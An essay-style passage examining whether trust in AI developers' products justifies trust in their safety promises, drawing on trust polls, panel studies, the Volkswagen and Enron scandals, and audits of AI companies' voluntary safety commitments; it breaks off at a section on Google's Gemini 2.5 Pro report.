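People trust some AI developers more than others, and a general dislike of AI can't explain the difference. Laughlin reported that net trust in Gemini, Google's assistant, rose by 6 points between April 2025 and April 2026, while net trust in xAI fell by 5.5. Seven of the ten brands lost trust over the year.

A little-known company can't have a high net trust score among all adults, even if most people who know it like it, so the last column of this table counts only people with an opinion.

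| Brand | Change in net trust over the year | Had no opinion | Trusted it, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | 32% | 56% |

*The last column is calculated from Morning Consult's rounded percentages for March and April 2026.*

According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults using ChatGPT grew from 34% in early 2025 to 44% a year later, but net trust in OpenAI fell. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people judge AI companies mainly by their products, because companies whose products improved and gained users should then have gained trust too. Gemini fits better, since it gained both users and trust, but people already knew Google well from its search engine. None of these changes shows how much people would have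 trusted the same company if its product had been better or worse.

Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of the reputations of America's most visible companies (Axios, 2026). The poll's method partly explains the difference from Morning Consult's results, in which the two companies had similar net trust among all adults. According to Axios, respondents rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and about 325 people rated each one. People who know Anthropic well enough to rate it are probably unusual, because most Americans had no opinion of it.

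The ranking also measures more than trust. The Harris Poll combines seven dimensions of reputation into one score, including trust and character, but also the direction of the company's business and its relevance (how meaningful and present it is in society). A company could rise in the ranking because it is growing fast and much talked about, even if nobody thought better of its ethics.

Anthropic's conduct may also explain part of its position. The Harris Poll collected its ratings between 13 February and 3 March 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The company had refused to lift safeguards that stop customers from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios wrote that the refusal infuriated the Trump administration.

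Someone who rated Anthropic's character higher after hearing about the dispute wouldn't be making the accountant's inference, because she would be judging the company by something it did. The refusal was also fairly good evidence, since refusing a powerful customer is costly and a company that cared only about sales would be less likely to do it. But it is evidence mainly about that one commitment. If she also assumed that Anthropic tests its models thoroughly and keeps them secure, she would be inferring one kind of good conduct from another, as the French students did with the printer manufacturer.

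Claude's quality and its customers' politics could also have helped Anthropic's reputation. Republicans and Democrats rated the company within 1 point of each other. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024, and the gap also widened for several other technology companies. The dispute might have reduced Anthropic's support among Republicans and increased it among Democrats, which would have kept a similar gap from opening. To separate these influences, pollsters would need ratings from before and after the dispute, along with data on each respondent's experience with Claude.

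Anthropic's good reputation has not led many people to trust it to judge its own work. In June 2026, Verasight asked whether people trusted the company or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the other 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to say.

### One product in different countries

ChatGPT is broadly the same product around the world, but people's trust in it varies widely. In Morning Consult's surveys in 28 countries, its net trust was 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India, compared with 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain and 3.0 in Canada. Any differences in how well it works across languages can't explain why Nigerians trust it so much more than Canadians do.

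The direction of change also varied by country. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 9.9 in India but fell by 1.4 in the United States and 6.5 in Australia. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT grew by more than 15 points in a year, and Laughlin found that trust rose along with it. The rise in Japan is consistent with a halo effect, but the fall in the United States is not, even though people in both countries could see the models improve.

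Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which found a similar pattern in the workplace. More than 80% of respondents in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI in their jobs, and trust in it was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used AI regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. The survey was online, so it probably overrepresented young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In Nigeria, that could make both use and trust look higher than they are.

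High use and high trust in the same country don't show that use makes individuals more trusting. People in a growing economy may expect more from new technology, which could make them quicker to adopt it and more willing to trust the companies that sell it. General trust in institutions may matter as well. In the Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI cites, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Americans' distrust of AI companies may therefore be part of a wider distrust of institutions that has little to do with AI.

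### Following the same people

Panel studies survey the same people several times, so they can show whether people's trust changes after they start using a product. Few of the panels on AI include questions about the developer, but the panels show how opinions of the product develop.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, had people return for repeated sessions. Over time, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. They also disclosed more about themselves. The chatbot's skill may have made it more likeable, but people may also feel closer to anything they talk to regularly.

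For programmers, longer experience had a more mixed effect. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. Reports of increased trust were more common just after students first used it, and reports of decreased trust were more common after extended use. Yet by then, students also agreed more strongly that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. They may have learned both how good the tool could be and how often they needed to check it. If the accountant is like them, six months of good work could leave her more impressed with her assistant but no more willing to rely on it.

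*Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI* (2025) comes closer to testing for a halo effect. It surveyed American employees three times, measuring both cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on feelings. Employees with more cognitive trust in AI tended to have more affective trust later, and vice versa, so each kind of trust may strengthen the other.

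That study used a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether one measure predicts later values of another after adjusting for the second measure's earlier values. The basic model can mix changes within a person with lasting differences between people, such as a general enthusiasm for AI that raises all of someone's answers. A more careful version compares each person's answers with their own average to test whether trust rises after someone becomes more impressed than usual.

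Researchers have used this version to study trust in news, which poses a similar problem. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* (2025) surveyed 1,294 people four times around the 2022 French election. For a right-wing alternative channel, trust in news led people to watch more. For more traditional television channels, watching led people to trust news more. If AI companies differ in the same way, using one developer's products might increase trust in that developer, while another's users might trust it more than non-users do because people who already trusted it were more likely to choose its products.

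Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, set out an analysis of similar data on AI, from Americans who answered questions about their favourite AI six times between late 2024 and mid-2025. It tests whether people trust an AI more after finding it more useful than usual, or less after finding it creepier. The panel began with 1,007 people and ended with 434. If those who had lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers would make the effect of experience on trust look more positive than it is. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Human Machine Communication (HMC)*, say that the data are complete and several analyses are still in progress.

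The panel study *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) measured trust in Microsoft Copilot among employees of a state transport department before they had access to it and again in the eighth week. The employees also received training during those weeks, and the first questionnaire asked about their expectations while the second asked about their experience. Any change in trust could therefore come from the product, the training or the new wording. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese students four times over 18 months and measured usefulness, trust and ethical concerns separately. Data like these could show whether ethical concerns fade as a tool becomes more useful.

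The questions in these panels are mainly about the AI itself. To study the accountant's inference, researchers would have to ask people about a developer's promises before any of them had used its products, and again after some had. They would also have to record what each person had heard about the company between the two surveys, because a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could change people's answers more than several months of using the product.

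## Admired companies whose ethical claims proved false

Criminal investigations can sometimes show whether a company's claims are true, while surveys can usually show only whether people believe them. Volkswagen and Enron both made claims about their ethics while people admired their performance, and investigators later established what employees had been doing at the time.

### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

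In late 2008, Volkswagen began selling a diesel Jetta in the United States as a "Clean Diesel" car. American limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog and childhood asthma, had recently become much stricter. Volkswagen advertised that its technology cut these emissions by 90% and that the cars met the standards of all 50 states, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017). Over seven years, Americans bought or leased more than 550,000 diesels from Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi. The average price was about $28,000, the FTC said when it first sued.

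The company aimed much of its advertising at environmentally conscious buyers. Its marketers had concluded that these people talked themselves into buying "lesser cars" to be responsible. With a clean car that was also fun to drive, they would not have to compromise and would have no wrongdoing to excuse through moral rationalization.

In fact, Volkswagen's cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official emissions test. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

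In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that some of its engineers objected in 2006, and that a supervisor heard their objections that November, decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. The agreement also lets readers compare what outsiders heard with what was happening inside the company.

| When | What outsiders heard | Inside the company |
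|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 | A supervisor promoted "green diesel" at an event with California's governor | The same supervisor had let the project proceed, knowing the cars could pass the tests only with the software |
| February 2010 | A Super Bowl advertisement showed "Green Police" waving a clean-diesel Audi through a roadblock | Employees were developing a second generation of cars with similar software |
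| 2014 | Volkswagen told owners that a software update would improve their cars | The update also helped the cars recognise a test, by checking whether the steering wheel was turning |
| October 2014 | Employees told Californian regulators that driving patterns and technical problems explained high emissions on the road | Supervisors had decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate |

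Cheating made the cars better to own. The supervisors had realised that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and attracted enough American buyers. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, a roomier boot and longer gaps between services. An honest company with equally good engineers would have had to sell a less attractive car, or none. A likelihood ratio can fall below 1 in this way because some of the qualities that drivers admired were easier to achieve by breaking the rules.

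### Who believed it, and what they could have known

Buyers had almost no way to check the claim, since detecting the software took sophisticated equipment. In a 2015 online ad, a woman held a white scarf to a Volkswagen's exhaust and showed that the scarf stayed clean. A scarf can catch soot, but nitrogen oxides are gases and pass through it.

Experts believed the claim too. Green Car Journal named the 2009 Jetta diesel and the 2010 Audi A3 diesel its Green Car of the Year, citing their fuel efficiency, lower carbon emissions, fun driving and ability to meet all 50 states' emissions requirements. Reviewers could judge the driving and measure the fuel consumption, but those without equipment for measuring exhaust on the road had to rely on the official certificate for the emissions.

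Audi then advertised the award during the Super Bowl. A buyer might have counted the government certificate, the magazine's award and the advertisement as three reasons to believe the cars were clean. But for nitrogen oxides, all three depended on the same laboratory test, which the software had been written to pass. The accountant would make the same mistake if she counted six good months as six separate pieces of evidence about her assistant's developer.

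Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem by measuring emissions from three diesel vehicles on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the limit. Some Volkswagen employees knew the results by March 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported high emissions from both older models and newer ones that used a different cleaning technology, which made a fault in a single component an unlikely explanation.

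California's regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and ran more tests. For more than a year, the company gave false explanations and offered supposed fixes. Regulators eventually threatened not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that some cars controlled emissions differently in laboratory tests than on the road. On 3 September, Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

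It isn't clear that admiration for Volkswagen delayed the discovery of its emissions cheating. The EPA did its checks in the laboratory regardless of who made the car, so special trust in Volkswagen isn't needed to explain why it didn't test on the road. Volkswagen's lies account for most of the delay after the road study. Officials may have given a respected carmaker the benefit of the doubt when they first looked for a technical cause, but the plea agreement doesn't record what they thought of the company. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices, a remedy for weak testing that would have worked regardless of how much anyone admired Volkswagen.

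### The penalties

Green Car Journal withdrew the Green Car of the Year awards it had given Volkswagen and Audi, the first time it had withdrawn an award. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had software that cheated emissions tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VW and Audi give back Green Car of the Year awards* (2015). In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for employees' destruction of evidence. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accepted an independent monitor for up to three years. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

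Federal sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of at least $17.1 billion for Volkswagen. Prosecutors took about 20% off for cooperation, then credited the company with the roughly $11 billion it had already agreed to pay customers and an environmental fund. The Los Angeles Times (2017) noted that the total would have bankrupted many companies, but Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash.

The business Volkswagen lost because customers stopped trusting it is harder to measure. JURIST's *FTC sues Volkswagen for false advertising* (2016) reported that American sales had taken "a major hit" and that the chief executive had left. But regulators were withholding the certificates Volkswagen needed to sell new diesel models in the United States, so some sales would have been lost even if no customer had minded the cheating. A researcher could measure the effect of lost trust by comparing sales of Volkswagen's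 petrol cars, which the company could still sell, with those of similar petrol cars from other makers.

### Enron's code of ethics

Enron, a Houston energy company, had perhaps the best-known code of ethics of any company that committed fraud. In the foreword to its 64-page *Code of Ethics* (July 2000), the chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote that he wanted the company to enjoy "a reputation for fairness and honesty". The code said that Enron would deal with stockholders candidly, and defined integrity partly as keeping its word: "When we say we will do something, we will do it". It told employees to avoid even the appearance of improper share trading.

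Enron's share price peaked at about $90 in August 2000. In November 2001, the public learned that the company had overstated its earnings by several hundred million dollars, and by January 2002 a share was worth 67 cents. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, many directors had sold shares before the news came out, while employees with Enron shares in their retirement accounts were prevented from selling.

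Clikeman's *Enron* recounts that *Fortune* had named Enron America's most innovative company for six years. The magazine also ranked it first for quality of management. *Bottom Line Energy Issues* (2001), published in *Buildings*, reported these honours alongside the news that Enron's financial statements had been unreliable for four years. Enron's accounts were therefore false for much of the time that *Fortune* was honouring it.

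Enron made its profits look larger partly through mark-to-market accounting, in which a company records a contract at its current market value. This works well for publicly traded shares, whose prices anyone can look up, but many of Enron's contracts had no established market. A company that signs a 20-year contract to supply power might value it at $100 million and record much of that as profit at once. If the estimate is too high, the error may not show for years. The managers who make the estimate also benefit from a high one.

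Outsiders could have known that such profits rested on estimates, though not that Enron was falsifying its accounts. A few were suspicious. In March 2001, the journalist Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* whether Enron's shares were overpriced, and pointed out that it was hard to tell how the company made its money. *Fortune* had just honoured Enron for innovation, so its admiration for the company did not keep it from publishing her doubts.

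Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had much better access. Its Houston office charged Enron $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen may have been impressed by its client, but it also stood to lose a great deal of money by challenging it, which could explain its failure without any halo effect.

Enron's employees also thought well of the company. According to its press release *Enron Named #22 Of "100 Best Companies To Work For In America"*, carried by CSRwire, *Fortune* based the ranking mainly on a 57-question survey of randomly selected staff. Most employees could judge their pay and colleagues but never saw how the company valued its contracts. Reported profits may also have made their answers more favorable. Research at the University of Maryland, described by CFO, found that companies' financial performance predicted employee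 satisfaction better than the reverse.

Enron is a weaker parallel than Volkswagen to the accountant's inference. Volkswagen's diesels really were enjoyable to drive, just as her assistant is good at reconciling ledgers, but much of Enron's financial success was invented. Investors who believed its figures had reason to admire its managers, and their mistake was believing the figures. Enron also wrote its code of ethics for employees, so it's unclear how many people outside the company had read it or relied on it. In the code, the company reserved the right to change or end its policies at any time.

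### Ratings of many companies

*Fortune*'s ratings of admired companies cover hundreds of firms, so they offer broader evidence than two scandals on whether success usually improves a company's ethical reputation. The magazine asks executives, directors and analysts to rate large companies on nine qualities, including social responsibility. Collins, in *Assessing business performance*, notes that Apple ranked first on all nine for many years. He thinks it more likely that people gave "their general impression nine times" than that Apple was excellent in every respect.

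Brown and Perry proposed a way to remove the influence of past financial results from these ratings. They estimate the rating that a company's financial results would predict, then subtract it from the rating the company received. A positive score means raters thought better of the company than its finances alone would suggest. Suppose a very profitable company is rated 8.0 when its finances predict 7.5, and a less profitable one is rated 6.5 when its finances predict 5.5. After the adjustment, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.0, so the less profitable company ranks higher.

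The adjustment can remove too much. If profitable companies can afford cleaner factories, part of the link between profit and perceived responsibility is real ("true halo"), and subtracting it makes those companies look less responsible than they are. The adjusted figure is also still based on opinions. If executives rate a company as ethical because they admire its clever products, the adjustment leaves that influence in place unless the financial results capture it. In the title of a 1995 critique, Baucus accused the method of prolonging the life of a "terminally ill" measure of corporate social performance.

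Brown and Perry used ratings from 1991. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011) found a weaker link between financial performance and reputation in later ratings, and showed in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance* that it was important to account for a company's industry. So financial success may influence a company's reputation without determining it.

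Opinions of a company's character can also change when its results do. In *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, Rosenzweig (2007) noted that Dell topped *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, as its performance slumped, commentators blamed complacency and hubris. Dell might have become complacent, but Rosenzweig was concerned that people often infer a company's character from its performance. To judge whether a company is complacent, an outsider needs evidence collected before the results came in.

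### Prestige in front of a jury

Jury verdicts are a more direct test than ratings because jurors have to decide whether a company did something wrong. In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) studied employment discrimination lawsuits against 826 large companies that *Fortune* had surveyed between 1998 and 2008. They found 791 cases. Excluding those that settled or that a judge dismissed left 556 jury verdicts, and the company lost 297 of them.

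McDonnell and King measured a company's status by its overall *Fortune* score, and its reputation as an employer by its place on the magazine's list of the best companies to work for. They compared companies one standard deviation above average with those one standard deviation below, controlling for size, profitability, industry and the type of discrimination, among other things.

| | Lower | Higher |
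|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing, by status | – | About 10% lower |
| Predicted punitive damages, by status | $1.3 million | $3.1 million |
| Predicted punitive damages, by reputation as an employer | $1.3 million | $3.6 million |

Punitive damages are money a jury awards to punish the company, on top of compensation for the employee's losses. McDonnell and King argue that jurors expect good behaviour from an admired company, so they read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Once jurors decide the company did discriminate, they feel betrayed and punish it more. The researchers call this extra punishment a "halo tax". A reputation as a good employer had no detectable effect on whether the company lost, perhaps because jurors hadn't heard of that reputation until the plaintiff's lawyers brought it up.

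Overall, admiration seems to have cost these companies money. If an admired company is 10% less likely to lose but pays 2.35 times as much in punitive damages when it does, its expected punitive damages are about twice those of a less admired company. McDonnell and King nevertheless conclude that the courts favour prestigious companies, because many plaintiffs with uncertain cases receive nothing.

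Admired companies' lower chance of losing might not be a halo effect. They may discriminate less than other companies of the same size and profitability, or have better lawyers. McDonnell and King couldn't observe which defendants had actually discriminated, so they can't say how many guilty companies escaped liability because of their prestige. A defence lawyer told them that companies usually settle when the evidence is clear, so juries mostly see cases where it is unclear. A halo effect, if there is one, would influence juries most in those cases.

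The verdicts do fit an experiment the two researchers cite, in which people were more likely to see a good motive behind a price rise when the company had a good reputation. The cause of Volkswagen's high diesel emissions was similarly unclear from the time of the road study until the company's admission, so observers who admired its engineering could reasonably have suspected a technical fault before fraud.

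McDonnell and King also cite a study by Rhee and Haunschild in which companies with better reputations lost more market share after product recalls. If broken ethical promises have the same effect, an admired AI developer might lose more customers than an obscure one after a scandal. But customers learn from a recall that the product itself may be faulty, whereas the accountant's assistant would work just as well after its developer had skipped a promised test. In an article by Ayshford, King said he and McDonnell had not yet been able to measure how much lawsuits damage a company's status later on.

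### Why scandals make poor samples

People remember Volkswagen and Enron because their claims were false, while companies whose claims were true get less attention. Suppose 100 admired companies and 100 less admired ones all claim to be ethical, and that 10 of the admired companies and 20 of the others are lying. A history of corporate scandals covering the 10 admired liars could make readers suspicious of admired companies in general, even though those companies were only half as likely to lie. To learn whether admiration is a good guide to honesty, we would also need to count the 90 admired companies that told the truth.

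Counting exposed lies would not be enough to show whether admired companies lie more than others. Journalists and activists pay more attention to well-known companies, so they may catch more of their lies. But if people are slower to believe accusations against admired companies, some of those lies may stay hidden for longer. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. McDonnell and King mention research suggesting that people in reputable firms are more likely to break the law, but studies of detected offences could be biased in the same ways.

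A fairer method is to choose companies before knowing how they behaved. Fortune once did this to rate companies' environmental records. It spent three months examining the records of America's biggest manufacturers, those with annual sales of at least $400 million, and scored each from 0 to 10 in 20 categories. Comparing scores like these with the same companies' ratings for product quality would show how closely product quality and environmental conduct are related.

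The third vehicle in the road test that exposed Volkswagen was a BMW X5 diesel, which met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in most driving, though not on hilly rural roads. This supports BMW's emissions claim for that model but is weak evidence about the company's conduct in general. Volkswagen and BMW both had strong reputations for engineering and official certificates for their diesels, and a buyer could not have told from how well the cars drove which company's emissions claim to believe.

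## What audits of AI developers' promises found

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, guard them against theft and report openly on their risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check them. Wang, Huang and colleagues later checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

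The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. A company could therefore score zero on an indicator either because it had broken the commitment or because it had kept it without publishing evidence.

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI | Average | Apple |
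|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking its own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 3 | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 100% | 53% | 25% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 67% | 23% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 71% | 64% | 14% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
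| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 67% | 35% | 0% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, including its limitations.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements by discussion. The two disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about one in four. Two people scoring at random would have disagreed on about half. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic therefore means little, but scoring errors can't explain OpenAI's lead over Apple.

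### How one commitment became a score

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so this commitment matches the security part of the accountant's pledge. Wang and colleagues turned it into three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it.

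OpenAI scored two out of three. It earned the first point by describing its secure research environments and the third by describing AccessManager, an internal tool that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. It missed the second because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

Anthropic also scored two, but for different reasons. It described specific protections for its weights and mentioned an insider-risk programme in its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy also discussed managing access but did not specify that this applied to weights, so Anthropic missed the third point. Nvidia scored zero. It sold related security services but did not clearly say that it used them for its own models.

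The paper's summary gives the average score for this commitment as 17%, while its detailed results give 23%. The averages differ because of Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop advanced models. Counting Palantir as failing all three questions gives 17%, and counting it as passing them by default gives 23%. Ten of the other 15 companies scored zero.

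A point for access control shows that a company described a control, not that the control worked. In September 2024, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee about weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal GPT-4. AccessManager may have fixed the problem. Either way, the audit's rules did not allow his testimony to affect the score.

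### Why the best-known developers scored highest

The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Prominence in AI therefore predicted a higher score, which at face value puts the likelihood ratio for a prominent developer well above 1.

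The seven companies that signed first also scored higher than the eight that signed in September 2023, at 69% compared with 45%. But the first seven were the same six large developers plus Inflection, a start-up that scored 37%, so the audit can't separate the effect of signing early from that of being a large developer.

Prominent companies also do not necessarily have the best products. Microsoft came fourth even though the researchers treated Phi-4, a small model, as its flagship. Apple came last, although *Fortune*'s raters had ranked it first for social responsibility for many years. It had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which may partly explain its low score.

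The scoring rules gave the six members of the forum points on two indicators about sharing information just for being members. Other rules made little sense for some companies. Half of the 16 did not make models that generate audio or images, but Wang and colleagues still gave them full marks for labelling such content. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

These rules explain little of the gap. Excluding the two forum indicators and the commitments on model weights and AI-generated content leaves 21 indicators, of which members met 71% and the other companies met 38%.

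Differences in disclosure could explain much more of the gap. A large developer has staff to write long reports on each model and answer questions from governments, and each of these documents can earn it points. A small company might run the same tests and publish a single page. The large developers may also have actually done more, since testing costs money. The audit can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

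Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for good steps even when its other actions worked against them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

The researchers made three recommendations to governments that ask for such promises. One is to specify what a company must do and what evidence would be enough, because nobody can tell when a company has done enough to "protect children". Another is to give different commitments to different kinds of company, so that a company that builds no models isn't promising to protect model weights.

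The third is to make the promises checkable, for example by having each company publish a report after six months listing what it did for each commitment. Ideally, the reports would also show what the company changed because of its promise, since a company that already tested its models before July 2023 could earn every point for testing without changing anything. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, but they did not treat the page as proof that the company had kept those commitments.

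### Grades from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) depends more on expert judgement. Seven specialists in AI and its governance reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded nine companies in six areas against an absolute standard. The evidence covered 37 indicators and included news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Each company's overall grade is an average of its grades in the six areas.

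| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety Index grade, 2026 (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the survey | Had published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | – | D− (0.88) | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.87) | No | No |
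| xAI | – | F (0.65) | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) | No | No |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | No | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available AI models and have the three best grades. A customer who chose an assistant only for its quality would probably end up with one of the better-graded companies. But the best grade is only a C+, and the institute concluded that even the top companies were far from adequate. Capability may help a customer choose between developers without giving her good reason to believe any one developer's pledge.

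The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institute selected companies mainly because they had highly capable models, so the grades provide little information about developers of less capable ones. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it let those companies describe practices the reviewers might otherwise have missed.

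Capability may have raised some grades directly. One of the six areas, current harms, includes four sets of safety benchmarks, and scores on such benchmarks often correlate with general capability. Recalculating the overall scores from the published letter grades without that area leaves the top four companies in the same order, but raises xAI, which got an F for current harms, to about the same level as Alibaba Cloud.

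The grades also depend on the reviewers' values. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. Someone who opposes such a ban might think a company was right not to sign. The institute also acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful.

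### What the safety frameworks say

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined later and that 12 companies had published such policies.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 AI developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected because the criteria came from industries with decades of practice, but a company that copied the developers' best existing practice on each criterion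 would have scored 54%.

Many of the promises were worded so vaguely that they would be hard to break. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company's framework only rules out "severe" risk, an outsider can't show that the company has exceeded its limit.

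Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, while Wang and colleagues scored what companies said they had done. A company could score well on the first by promising a great deal and on the second by describing a great deal, even if it did little of what it promised or described.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Audits of this kind cover many promises, but in little detail. The histories of four well-known promises are more detailed, but all four attracted attention because something seemed to have gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI developers keep their promises.

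In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the computing power AI researchers need for their experiments.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

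OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical work about future ones.

In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five senators also asked OpenAI to describe how it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or else to say what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI answered that it would keep the promise by putting the computing power towards, in NDTV's words, "safety-related research over multiple years".

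That answer covers more kinds of work than the original announcement, which was about controlling superintelligence. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could reasonably count. But counting all safety research would make the promise much easier to keep, because the company already needs some of that research to make its current products safe.

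The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had ten times as much, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get equal shares each year or most of the computing power in the fourth year. The senators left out the July 2023 date in their question, which suggests that readers could easily think OpenAI had promised more than it had.

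The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. To check its progress, an outsider would need to know how much computing power the company had in July 2023 and how much of that has since gone to this research.

OpenAI scored highest in the White House audit, and the audit's evidence ended in the year OpenAI disbanded the team. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework. Their rules excluded news reports such as Kahn's, and the 20% pledge was not one of the White House commitments.

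### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on important new models, and these reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". Wang and colleagues gave Google the point for publishing such a report on an earlier Gemini model.

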